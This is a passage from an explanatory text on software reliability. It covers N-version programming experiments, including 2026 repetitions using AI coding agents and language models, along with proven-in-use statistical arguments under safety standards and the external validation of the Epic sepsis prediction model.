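| They are identical copies | 1 in 1,000 |

The second program therefore reduces the risk by a factor of 10 instead of 1,000. If the first program has failed on an input, that input is a hard one, so the second program's chance of failing on it is 1 in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000. The beta factor, the share of each program's failures that also affect the other, is about 10 percent.

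A majority vote among three programs helps even less in this example. On a hard input, at least two of the three fail with probability 0.028, which gives 2.8 failures per 10,000 inputs overall. A single program fails only 3.6 times as often.

Eckhardt and Lee used an invented distribution of difficulty in which a single program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, five would be enough to bring the failure probability of a majority vote below one in a billion, but under their model it would take 17. And if more than half of all programmers would write a program that fails on some input, adding programs makes the vote more likely to be wrong on that input.

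The formula describes an average over many possible pairs of programs. A particular pair can do much better, or never fail together at all, but nobody can tell this just from knowing that two teams wrote the programs separately.

### Using different methods on purpose

In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to teams that work differently. An input that is hard for people using one method may be easy for people using another. With a separate difficulty for each method, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures whether the two difficulties rise and fall together:

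P(both fail) = (average difficulty for A) × (average difficulty for B) + covariance of the two difficulties

A covariance can be negative, so two programs can in principle fail together less often than independence predicts. In the example above, if method A has trouble with one set of inputs and method B with an entirely different set, the two programs never fail together.

*Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes an experiment on nuclear reactor protection programs written by teams in England, Norway and Finland. Experimenters later put the original faults back, one at a time, and measured how often each pair of faults caused failures together. Some pairs did so thousands of times more often than independence predicts, and others far less often. In the pairs that failed together less often than predicted, one program's fault always produced a wrong 1 and the other's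 a wrong 0, so the two programs could not both be wrong at once.

Nobody had planned that result, and planning it is difficult. Managers can easily require different programming languages, but Bishop found that language had little relation to the number of common design faults. Different specifications might help more, but they could also contradict each other. Littlewood and Miller's model shows that deliberate diversity can work, but not which differences a project should pay for.

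Some of the extra coincident failures also come from the task itself. Suppose an output is true if any of several conditions is true. A program that wrongly evaluates one condition still gives the correct output if another condition is true, so its error shows only when all the others are false. Two programs with unrelated errors will therefore both be correct on most inputs, and their errors will show on the same few. If the correct output is false on 1 input in 10, they fail together about ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

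Bishop notes that the missile task contains many such conditions and may therefore be something of a worst case. This is a serious objection to generalizing from the size of the 1986 effect. But it does not justify assuming that programs fail independently, because NASA later found coincident failures in a task that left little room for this kind of masking.

### The critics and the reply

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, criticized the experiment for years. Around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes the criticisms one by one.

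The critics complained mainly that the students had worked casually. They said that N-version programming is a disciplined process with rules for development, testing and communication, and that a classroom exercise with 200 acceptance tests could not measure it. They cited their own experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which six teams each wrote a version of a flight-control program. Of the 82 faults removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

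Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were in addition to the students' own testing, and that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier Los Angeles experiments with published failure rates. They acknowledged that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard inputs. The most experienced participant, who had more than ten years of professional scientific programming experience, made mistakes that coincided with those of a student with no professional experience.

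Their best answer to the comparison of results was that the Los Angeles team had counted identical faults, whereas independence is a property of failures. Many of the coincident failures in 1986 came from faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs. A low count of identical faults is therefore weak evidence of how often programs fail together, and the critics had published no test of joint failures.

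The critics also thought that Knight and Leveson's six-page specification gave programmers less room to differ than their own 64-page one. Knight and Leveson answered that theirs was short because it left out all advice on how to solve the problem, while the longer document prescribed algorithms and intermediate results. The Los Angeles team had itself concluded that part of its specification said too much, which seems to weaken the critics' argument.

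Another objection was that a vote produces a wrong answer only if a majority of the programs make the same error. If three programs give three different answers, the voter can at least detect that something has failed. Knight and Leveson said that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Each position suits a different kind of system. A railway can turn its signals red when the computers disagree, but an aircraft has to keep flying.

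Knight and Leveson were right on the narrow question of independence. A NASA group that included Kelly ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. According to Bishop, an average group of three programs in that experiment failed only about four times less often than a single program.

The critics were at least partly right that a better process helps. In a 1993 flight-control experiment that Lyu helped run, the average group of three programs was about 13 times as reliable as a single program after one round of acceptance tests. After a second, more demanding round, 11 of the 12 programs had no known faults. But much of that improvement came from better individual programs, which would also have helped someone who planned to use only one.

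### Three ordinary programs or one good one?

Using different programs can improve reliability even if they don't fail independently. In the 1986 data, the average group of three was 19 times as reliable as the average single program. The improvement would have been more than 600 times if the programs had failed independently, but a factor of 19 is still valuable if the alternative is less reliable.

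A project with the budget for three programs could instead spend it all on one. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that several ordinary programs would be more reliable than even the best single program the industry could produce, and that this matters most where failure is expensive. In the worked example, voting improves reliability by a factor of 3.6, so the extra money would have to make a single program more than 3.6 times as reliable to be better spent there. On the 1986 figures, the required improvement is more than 19 times. That would be hard to achieve through additional testing, because each further fault takes longer to find and usually matters less.

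Hatton also expected the advantage to grow as programs improved. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, tested this by removing the worst programs from the 1986 set one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The gain from voting fell from 19 to 7, then rose irregularly to as much as 92, which broadly supports Hatton.

NASA's data showed the opposite pattern. Its programs ran under six sets of conditions, some with failed sensors. Voting reduced failures by factors of 64 and 12 under the two sets of conditions where single programs failed most often, but only by factors of 2 to 5 under the other four. Littlewood and colleagues accept that neither experiment was designed to answer this question. They conclude that the trend can go either way and that nobody can predict its direction for a new system.

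The blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009) reports that the computer scientist Lui Sha compared spending a fixed amount of time and money on several versions of a program with spending it all on one, and almost always preferred one reliable program.

Hatton's case is reasonable as a bet but does not support a general rule. The published experiments compare three programs with one of the same quality, but a project choosing between the two approaches needs to know how three programs compare with one that received three times the effort. According to Knight and Leveson, only one of the university experiments up to 1990 had compared N-version programming with alternatives. Diversity is most attractive when a project has already done all the useful testing it can on one program and still needs more reliability.

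### Aircraft, railways and reactors

Engineers were already using pairs of different programs in safety-critical systems before the argument was settled. The Airbus A310 used two different programs on different microprocessors to control the slats and flaps on its wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount for long enough, the system disconnected itself and the crew used backup procedures. Swedish State Railways used two programs to control points and signals around Gothenburg, and any difference between their outputs turned the signals red.

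These systems stop when their programs disagree, so they need only two. In the worked example, such a pair would miss at most 1 failure in 10,000 inputs, compared with 2.8 for a majority vote among three programs. However, the pair stops more often, so it suits only systems that have a safe way to stop.

The computers on later Airbus aircraft have to keep controlling the flight. Bishop describes them as self-checking pairs, in which one computer monitors another that runs different software. If the two disagree by more than a set margin, the pair shuts down and another pair with a different mix of software takes over. In Canadian CANDU reactors, two different computer systems each operate their own shutdown mechanism, and either can stop the reactor without comparing its results with the other's.

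Comparing outputs is difficult because correct programs can give different answers. When two trains approach the same junction, a signalling program may hold either one. If two correct programs hold different trains, a voter has to make sure that the final signals all belong to one plan. Designers can add points at which the programs agree on intermediate results, but each such point makes the programs more alike.

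Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that keeping the teams apart would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, and Boeing considered that communication an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. Boeing used different types of processor instead, as Airbus also did.

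Boeing's reasoning has considerable merit, since a separate team would probably not have repeated the Patriot's partial conversion to a more accurate clock. But two teams working from the Hakuto-R requirements might both have written a rule that rejected the laser's readings at the crater rim, because both would have received the same information about the terrain. Where the requirements are in doubt, Bishop suggests using diversity at a higher level, with protective systems that perform different functions.

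Popov, Strigini and Romanovsky note in *Choosing Effective Methods for Design Diversity* that parallel channels in nuclear protection systems commonly read and process plant data separately. If the channels also measure different physical quantities, an event that gives one channel misleading readings may not affect the other.

Service experience provides only weak evidence about the benefit of diversity. As of 2001, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no catastrophic failure due to software design faults in the systems that used it. Voters had sometimes overruled a program, but a brief hardware fault or a slight difference between two correct programs can also cause that. The regulators who approved the Airbus aircraft treated diversity as an additional reason for confidence and did not rely on it.

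A less expensive alternative to writing several programs is to run the same program again with a slightly different input. Paul Ammann and Knight tried this on the 1986 programs. According to a summary by Littlewood and colleagues, when a program had failed, the probability that it failed again on the changed input ranged from 0 to 99 percent, depending on the fault. The method helps with faults that affect isolated inputs, but not when the programmer has forgotten an entire case.

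### Forty-eight programs by AI agents

Cost was always the main obstacle to N-version programming, and AI has removed much of that cost. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (June 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents, which write, run and correct code with little human help. They used the original specification and the same kinds of tests.

The 2026 repetition combined five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, with 23 language models to write programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 acceptance tests. Most of the others failed to deliver the required program or delivered one that crashed at once.

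| | 1986, students | 2026, AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | About 700 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Inputs on which at least two failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected under independence | About 126 | 115 |

On the whole, the agents wrote better programs than the 1986 students, but the comparison is not quite fair. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* notes that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment. Some of the models may also have been trained on the specification, which has been public for 40 years.

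The programs in the 2026 repetition also did not fail independently. The ratio of observed to expected coincidences fell from about 10 to 3.7, but this does not mean that the AI programs were more independent than the students', because one program failed so often that it accounts for about 85 of the 115 expected coincidences. Within each language, the observed number was between 17 and 155 times the expected number.

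### One mistake about circles

The most common mistake was in two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is often not the smallest circle that contains them. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) almost form a straight line. They fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 6, these programs wrongly report that the points do not fit.

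Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This explanation is convincing for a smaller group of failures, where the specification did not say how to measure an angle. It is less convincing for the failures involving circles, because it is clear enough what it means for points to fit inside a circle. The programs used the wrong geometry, much as the students did when they forgot about 180 degrees.

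Published totals make it possible to work out how far the mistake had spread. In each of the three languages, at least two programs failed together on exactly 419 inputs, and the Rust programs failed only on the two circle conditions. Suppose 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. A vote among three programs then fails on those inputs whenever at least two of the three belong to the 18:

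- There are 153 ways to choose two of the 18, and 30 ways to add a program from outside the group, which makes 4,590 groups of three.
- Another 816 groups contain three of the 18.
- Together that is 5,406 of the 17,296 possible groups.

Now suppose two other programs fail together on 10 different inputs, causing another 46 groups to fail. This leaves 11,844 groups that never fail and an average of 130.99 failures per group, exactly as Ron and colleagues report. The total of 429 coincident failures also matches. Ron and colleagues do not describe the pattern in this way, so this is an inference, but a different pattern would be unlikely to match all three figures.

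### How much voting helped

Ron and colleagues emphasize that voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and call their result the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. Most of the reduction came from outvoting the worst program, since leaving that program out, without any voting, would have lowered the average to 173.

Voting did little to prevent the failures involving circles. If the inference is correct, a program chosen at random had a 37.5 percent chance of containing the shared failures, and a random group of three still had a 31 percent chance of failing on the same inputs. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts this for inputs on which more than a third of all programs fail.

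Choosing a better source of programs would have been more effective. All 11 accepted Codex programs processed the million inputs without a failure. A user could not have known this beforehand, and each combination of agent, model and language produced only one program, so another attempt might have turned out differently.

Programs that cost little to write may be more useful during testing than in service. If 18 programs disagree with 30 others about the same three points, a developer can find out which are right and correct the mistake before the final program is released. A vote would leave the mistake in place and rely on the majority being right. Bishop reports that comparing programs in this way found 31 of 33 distinct faults in a repeat of the reactor experiment. Neither comparison nor voting helps if all the programs make the same mistake.

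### Twelve models and 224 problems

A single task about missiles can't show how AI-written programs behave in general. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, July 2026) is a broader study, covering twelve models, five programming languages and 224 programming-contest problems chosen to be neither too easy nor too hard.

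After discarding programs that failed three basic tests, the researchers counted how often the rest solved a problem completely. A single program did so 88 percent of the time, compared with 90 percent for a vote among three and 91 percent for a vote among five. Voting helped less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. Failures coincided even more on extreme inputs, such as the largest values a problem permits, where a backup would be most useful.

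The study also tests deliberate diversity. Three programs from the same model achieved 27 percent of the possible improvement, compared with 44 percent when the group included different models. Changing the language helped less than changing the model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference, even though one prompt asked for unconventional solutions. In Littlewood and Miller's terms, switching models seems to change which inputs are hard, while changing the prompt mostly does not.

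Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. Some that failed on different inputs contained the same mistake, such as judging a grid by its overall size when the arrangement of its values mattered. Some models repeated the same error many times. On one problem, four models produced 209 of the 254 programs that were too slow for large inputs, and the strongest models produced none of them.

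No combination of models beat the best single model. The most reliable pair, whose programs voted together, solved 97 percent of the problems it attempted, and the better of the two models solved 98 percent alone. The researchers did not test the largest models available, so current systems may fail less often and on different inputs. But a stronger model is also harder for a group to beat, so anyone planning to combine several models by voting should first measure how well the best one does alone.

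## Proven in use: what a good service record says about a new system

A developer who chooses one good program instead of several still has to show that it is good enough. If the program has already run elsewhere, its service record can be part of the evidence. *Proven in use* is the argument that a component is safe enough for a new system because of its record in earlier ones. Safety standards for factories, railways, cars and aircraft allow some form of this argument, but they differ in how closely the new use must match the old.

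### What the standards require

IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a function that runs continuously, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 allows at most one in 100 million hours.

The 2010 edition, still in force in late 2026, offers three ways to justify using existing software, one of which is "proven in use". According to *Assessing Critical SW as "Proven in Use"* (Ladkin, 2013), this route requires only that the old and new uses be "sufficiently similar".

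A separate specification, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), is much stricter. The developer must document every combination of inputs, sequence of operations and timing that the proven-in-use claim covers, and show that each occurred in earlier service "with the same relative frequency". The hardware must also be identical. These rules apply only to SIL 1 and SIL 2, but according to IEC (2026), the third edition of the standard will include them and extend them to SIL 3 and SIL 4. Voting on that edition closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists it as expected in early 2027.

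For SIL 3 and 4, the 2003 edition of the railway standard EN 50129 recommended one million hours of operation and at least two years' experience with different equipment, along with a safety analysis and detailed records of even minor changes (quoted in Schäbe and Braband, 2015, *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*). A 2018 edition has since replaced the 2003 one.

The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 is in force for cars. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (Morikawa and Matsubara, 2020) reports that it sets numerical criteria such as length of service and failure rate. The paper interprets proven in use as requiring exactly the same compiled program on the same model of processor. A draft of the next edition, which ISO (2026) put to a vote on 14 October, keeps the proven-in-use argument.

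The aviation standard DO-178C lets a developer offer service history as evidence for previously developed software, meaning software from an earlier project. The value of that history depends on how closely the old environment matches the new one, how reliably users reported problems, and how the software has changed since.

### Three divided by the number of demands

A demand is one occasion on which a program has to do its job, such as processing one flight plan. If the program fails with probability p on each demand, and the demands are independent, the chance of n demands without a failure is:

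(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The largest p that still gives a clean record a 5 percent chance is the one for which e^(−np) = 0.05. This means np is about 3, so p is about 3/n. An assessor can therefore be 95 percent confident that the failure probability is below 3/n. For 99 percent confidence, the bound is 4.6/n. (Strictly, the 95 percent describes the method: if p were higher than 3/n, a clean record of this length would occur less than 5 percent of the time.)

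The same formula works for hours of continuous operation. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) lists the failure-free hours required at 95 percent confidence as 300,000 for SIL 1, 3 million for SIL 2 and 300 million for SIL 4. The million hours in the railway standard would therefore support only SIL 1. SIL 3 requires 30 times as many hours and SIL 4 requires 300 times as many, so at those levels most of the confidence has to come from the safety analysis and other evidence.

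If demands arrive at a steady rate, an assessor who has seen a period without failures cannot rule out an average time between failures of only a third of that period. NATS's flight-planning system had processed 15 million plans in about five years before it failed in 2023. The bound is 1 failure in 5 million plans, or about one every 20 months at 3 million plans a year. The record was therefore compatible with a failure rate that few airlines would have accepted.

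Even this calculation is too optimistic because of the 2021 rewrite. If the new version had run for two years, its own record could not rule out a failure every eight months.

Schäbe and Braband guess that Therac-25 machines had given about 50,000 treatments by the day before the first known accident. They then count each treatment as an hour of operation, which makes the record look longer than it was. Even if none of those treatments had a software failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in about 17,000 treatments. AECL's fault tree gave a probability for selecting the wrong mode that, read as a rate per treatment, is 1 in 250 million. To support that figure, AECL would have needed 750 million treatments without a failure.

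### When the mix of inputs changes

The bound applies only to the operational profile that produced the service record. Suppose a program handles ordinary inputs perfectly but fails on half of type B inputs, which make up 1 in 100,000 inputs in the old system and 1 in 10 in the new one.

| | Old use | New use |
|---|---|---|
| Share of type B inputs | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
| Failure probability per demand | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 20 |
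| Expected failures in 100,000 demands | 0.5 | 5,000 |

The failure rate rises ten-thousandfold, from 1 in 200,000 demands to 1 in 20, although nobody has changed the code. The fault could easily have gone unnoticed in the old system, where the probability of 100,000 demands without a failure was e^(−0.5), or about 60 percent. An assessor would calculate an upper bound of 3 failures in 100,000 demands from such a record. That bound is correct for the old system, but the new system's failure rate is more than 1,600 times the bound.

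A longer record could have revealed the fault, but the old system would have had to handle 600,000 demands to have a 95 percent chance of failing at least once. Sorting the old inputs by type would have been much quicker, because it would have shown that the record contained only about one input of type B. Ten tests on type B inputs would then have had a 99.9 percent chance of exposing the fault.

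Ladkin describes an invented but realistic temperature sensor. A hundred of these sensors have run for a total of more than half a million hours without a dangerous failure, enough for SIL 1 even at 99 percent confidence. The supplier then has to use new peripheral chips, which execute the old instructions in the same way but are more sensitive to harsh conditions. It sells the sensor with these chips to a plant that becomes extremely hot for a few hours every day.

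In the earlier plants, such heat was rare, and the operators shut the plant down afterwards, which restarted the sensor's software. In the new plant, the chips repeatedly report four errors at once, and the software runs out of space to record them and crashes about every two weeks. SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure in about 11 years. The new conditions were within the sensor's specification, so an assessor could easily have considered them sufficiently similar to the earlier ones.

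### How similar is similar enough?

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the old and new inputs must have identical distributions. In their example, technicians use a special combination of inputs to put a program into maintenance mode, where it stops doing its normal job. The service record normally leaves out that mode. If the new system occasionally produces the same combination by accident, the program will fail, even though its inputs otherwise match the old ones.

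A program's surroundings can also affect it in ways its developers don't know about. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a case in which a developer assured assessors that some software did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

The record must also include every failure, even hidden ones such as the software errors behind the Therac-20's blown fuses. The demands must be independent too, which is easiest if the program returns to the same starting state after each one, as many nuclear protection systems do.

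An operating system that runs for months is much harder to assess. Everything it receives between starting up and shutting down counts as one long input, and the same sequence will probably never occur again. Ladkin and Littlewood therefore reject a claim based on 100 million failure-free hours, although that would be more than enough for SIL 3. The Patriot's clock fault shows why the length of a run matters, because a thousand failure-free runs of one hour would have provided almost no evidence about a run of 100 hours.

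Schäbe and Braband consider such requirements stricter than necessary. They use a theorem about the combined effect of many rare, independent events to show that the usual formula holds approximately for a wide range of software. The environment must trigger the faults at random and must not change significantly, but it need not be identical.

They are probably right that small differences do little harm in most systems. But their theorem assumes a stable environment, so an engineer can't use it to judge whether a new environment is similar enough. In the example with type B inputs, nine out of ten inputs in the new system were ordinary, and the service record was still useless. A difference matters if it increases the share of inputs that the program handles badly, and an engineer who doesn't know about the fault can't see this from the overall similarity.

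### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems need failure rates that no practical test can demonstrate. A common requirement for the most critical systems on airliners is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of such a failure over 30 years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*), and each aircraft has many critical systems.

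Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. Such a system would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.1 million years, before its first failure. Running 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a first failure to 114 years.

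Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement did not avoid this problem when Butler and Finelli tried it with data from six experimental programs. In one program, removing faults had reduced the failure probability per input from 98 percent to less than 0.1 percent. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Across the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

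Testing becomes less productive over time because the faults that cause frequent failures appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing one of these faults hardly improves reliability, and there may be many of them.

Littlewood and Strigini also argue that if a program has run for some time without failing, an observer with no other information should give it an even chance of running that long again without failing. After five years without a failure, the chance of one in the sixth year is 1 in 6. The observer would have to see a billion hours without a failure to give the program an even chance of a billion more. Anyone who wants more confidence than this must already have good reasons to trust the program, such as its design or a mathematical proof, and Littlewood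 and Strigini doubt that such reasons are usually strong enough.

A very large fleet can eventually collect enough evidence. Showing with 95 percent confidence that a system meets the target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which a million cars could accumulate in about eight years if each drove an hour a day. The 1,000 airliners would need about 900 years. In either case, people would use the system for most of that time before anyone knew whether it met the target.

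Another solution is to design the system so that the software does not have to be so reliable. The protection system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England had a target of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), an assessor needs between 10,000 and 100,000 test demands to be 99 percent confident of such a figure (the 4.6/n formula gives 46,000). Littlewood and Strigini report that British nuclear guidelines did not allow anyone to assume a failure rate better than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software. Plants that need more protection must add a separate safety mechanism.

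### Carrying a record to a new profile

An old record can still be useful if the engineer knows how the mix of inputs has changed. Peter Bishop and Andrey Povyakalo derived cautious bounds for software whose operational profile differs from the one used in testing. They divide the inputs into classes and assume the worst about how failures are distributed among them.

If class i had nᵢ clean demands and fails with probability fᵢ, the chance of the whole clean record is about e to the power of −(n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + ...). For 95 percent confidence, the sum in brackets can be at most 3. The new failure probability is w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + ..., where wᵢ is the share of class i in the new use. It is highest when all the failures fall in the class with the least evidence for its new share, so:

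new failure probability ≤ 3 × the largest value of wᵢ/nᵢ

The formula assumes that the failure probabilities are small. For example, a program might have 100,000 clean demands of the ordinary type, which will make up 90 percent of its new use, and 1,000 clean tests on type B. For ordinary inputs, w/n is 0.9/100,000, and for type B it is 0.1/1,000. The second is larger, so the bound is 3 in 10,000. With 10,000 clean tests on type B, the bound falls to 3 in 100,000, the same as in the old system. The developer needs 10,000 new tests instead of 100,000 because the old record still counts for the ordinary inputs.

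This method depends on three assumptions:

- The engineer knows how many past demands fell into each class and how common each class will be.
- Every kind of input that matters belongs to one of the classes.
- Inputs within a class are equally likely to cause a failure in the old and new systems.

The last two are hard to check. An engineer might have sorted NATS's flight plans by airline, length or type of route without thinking of a class for plans with two duplicate waypoints in particular places. An engineer who put all ballistic missiles in one class would also have missed the Patriot's problem, unless they divided that class further by how long the system had been running.

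*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) applies a related idea to AI systems. It weights existing test results so that each class counts in proportion to its expected frequency in use. This gives a better estimate if every class has plenty of tests. But a single type B test in the old record would count 10,000 times as much as before, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on that result.

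Other methods combine a clean record with earlier reasons for confidence. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor states only a limited belief, and the calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with it. For example, an assessor might be 90 percent confident, from inspecting the code, that a program fails at most once in 100,000 demands. If the tests are independent, 10,000 demands without a failure are then enough for about 96 percent confidence that the program fails at most once in 10,000 demands. Without the earlier belief, 95 percent confidence in the same limit would take 30,000 failure-free demands.

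That is a useful reduction, but the assessor must justify the 90 percent with evidence other than the same service record. The method also assumes that the tests follow the profile of the new system. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) relaxes a different condition, the need for perfect records, by deriving bounds for when the assessor is unsure which types of failure occurred.

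### Why used software may still be the better choice

A good service record often can't prove statistically that a program is safe enough, but a replacement wouldn't necessarily be safer, because many of the faults in used software have already been fixed. Littlewood and Strigini, among the strongest critics of exaggerated reliability claims, still recommend reusing trusted designs and changing as little as possible.

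According to Littlewood and Strigini, some large systems eventually reach a stage where the next repair is as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it. They think the only way to become confident that a repair has not introduced a new fault is to run the program for a long time afterwards. The 2021 rewrite of NATS's software, for example, dropped a useful check.

Defenders of used software can also complain of a double standard. Ladkin and Littlewood note that IEC 61508 does not require anyone to demonstrate the failure rate of new software, which qualifies for a given SIL if its developer follows the recommended methods. In Ladkin's story, the sensor's supplier corrects the fault, analyses the code thoroughly and collects another half a million failure-free hours. These are too few to prove SIL 2 statistically, so a customer buys from a competitor that has poorer records but followed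 the prescribed development process.

This complaint is justified, but it is a better argument for demanding more evidence about new software than for accepting less about old software. The benefit of past repairs also depends on the old profile. Users report the faults they encounter, so developers remove the ones that matter most in the old system. The fault with type B inputs was one of the least urgent in the old system but would be by far the most urgent in the new one. Reused software is therefore likely to be better than a rewrite for the work it has already done, but the two may be equally unproven for new kinds of input.

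### Models that developers keep retraining

Morikawa and Matsubara considered whether a machine-learning component could be proven in use. They rated this approach as one of the two least demanding of five, because it needs little beyond good records and at least a year of service. But the program must stay exactly the same, so they concluded that "relearning is not allowed".

A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, accumulates about 3 million hours a month. If there are no failures, that supports an upper limit on the failure rate of one per million hours, about the SIL 2 level. If the manufacturer retrains the model every month, the count starts again and the claim never gets stronger. With ten years of failure-free driving on an unchanged model, the same fleet could support a limit of about one failure per 120 million hours.

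The manufacturer could argue that its retraining process has a good record, even if each model does not. Littlewood and Strigini analyse this argument for development methods in general. If nothing else is known, the probability that the next attempt succeeds after n successes in n attempts is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 60 good monthly releases, the next still has a 1 in 62 chance of being bad. And "good" here can mean only that a release met a fairly modest target, because a month of driving is too little to show that it met SIL 4.

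A more promising approach is to run the new model on recorded inputs from the old one's service. If it gives the same correct output on all n inputs, it has in effect passed n demands, and the 3/n bound applies to the old profile. If the recordings were part of the training data, the result will be too favourable. Recordings are also less informative for a model that controls a car, because braking earlier or steering differently changes what the cameras record next. And developers retrain a model to change some of its outputs, so people have to judge whether each difference is an improvement.

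Ordinary programs change too, and Schäbe and Braband say that a program with a corrected bug usually has to count as a different component. But its developers may be able to limit the effects of the change. The supplier in Ladkin's story rewrites the part that records errors but not the part that processes temperatures, and checks how the two interact. Morikawa and Matsubara see no comparably detailed way to trace the effects of retraining, which may alter the model's response to any input, so they conclude that the whole system needs validating again.

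## Trained models moved to new hospitals and new roads

A trained model can become less accurate when it is used unchanged in a hospital with different patients or a city with different traffic. Ordinary software has the same problem, but the limits of a trained model are harder to find in advance.

### Limits set by the training data

A programmer reading Ariane 5's code could see that the velocity conversion would fail above 32,767, but a trained model has no line of code that shows where it will fail. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match a large set of examples, so its operating envelope is roughly the range of conditions those examples cover. The developers may never have described that range.

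A model also gives an answer when an input is far outside the range of its training data. The first version of the Epic sepsis model, which predicts a dangerous reaction to infection, multiplied each measurement by a fixed weight, added the results and converted the total into a score. This arithmetic produces a score even for a patient unlike anyone in the training data. The Ariane 5 computer detected its overflow, but nothing about the sepsis score shows that the patient is unusual.

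Limits on individual inputs catch only the crudest problems, such as a body temperature of 98 degrees entered into a model that expects Celsius. The second version of the Epic model uses 66 features of each patient. Even if each feature could only be high or low, there would be 2⁶⁶ combinations, or about 74 billion billion, so a patient's values can each be normal even if that combination never occurred in training. Models are useful because they often work well on new combinations, but checking the values one at a time does not show which combinations will cause errors.

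Testers of ordinary programs often choose inputs just below and above a limit, such as 255 and 256 for the invented train's speed. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that testers cannot use this method on a learned component. Its behaviour may change just as abruptly, but no specification or line of code shows where.

### The Epic sepsis model in Michigan

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a US company that sells software for electronic patient records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a score for each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold.

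Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such models by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) found that the figure was only 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospitals, based on 38,455 hospitalizations of 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. The model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations (18 percent) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases of sepsis (67 percent).

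The model found 843 cases, or 33 percent of the total, about one for every eight patients it flagged. If staff had picked the same number of patients at random, they would have found about 18 percent. Only 183 of the patients the model found had not received antibiotics in time, and those were the patients an alert was most likely to help.

Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments use differently. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognized. The model also used antibiotics as an input, although a doctor who orders them usually already suspects an infection.

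Singh said that Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two groups had defined sepsis and its timing differently. The fall to 0.63 therefore doesn't isolate the effect of moving a model to another hospital. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence because it used one definition of sepsis at four US health systems. The original model's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so the hospital matters even when the definition stays the same.

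### The second version

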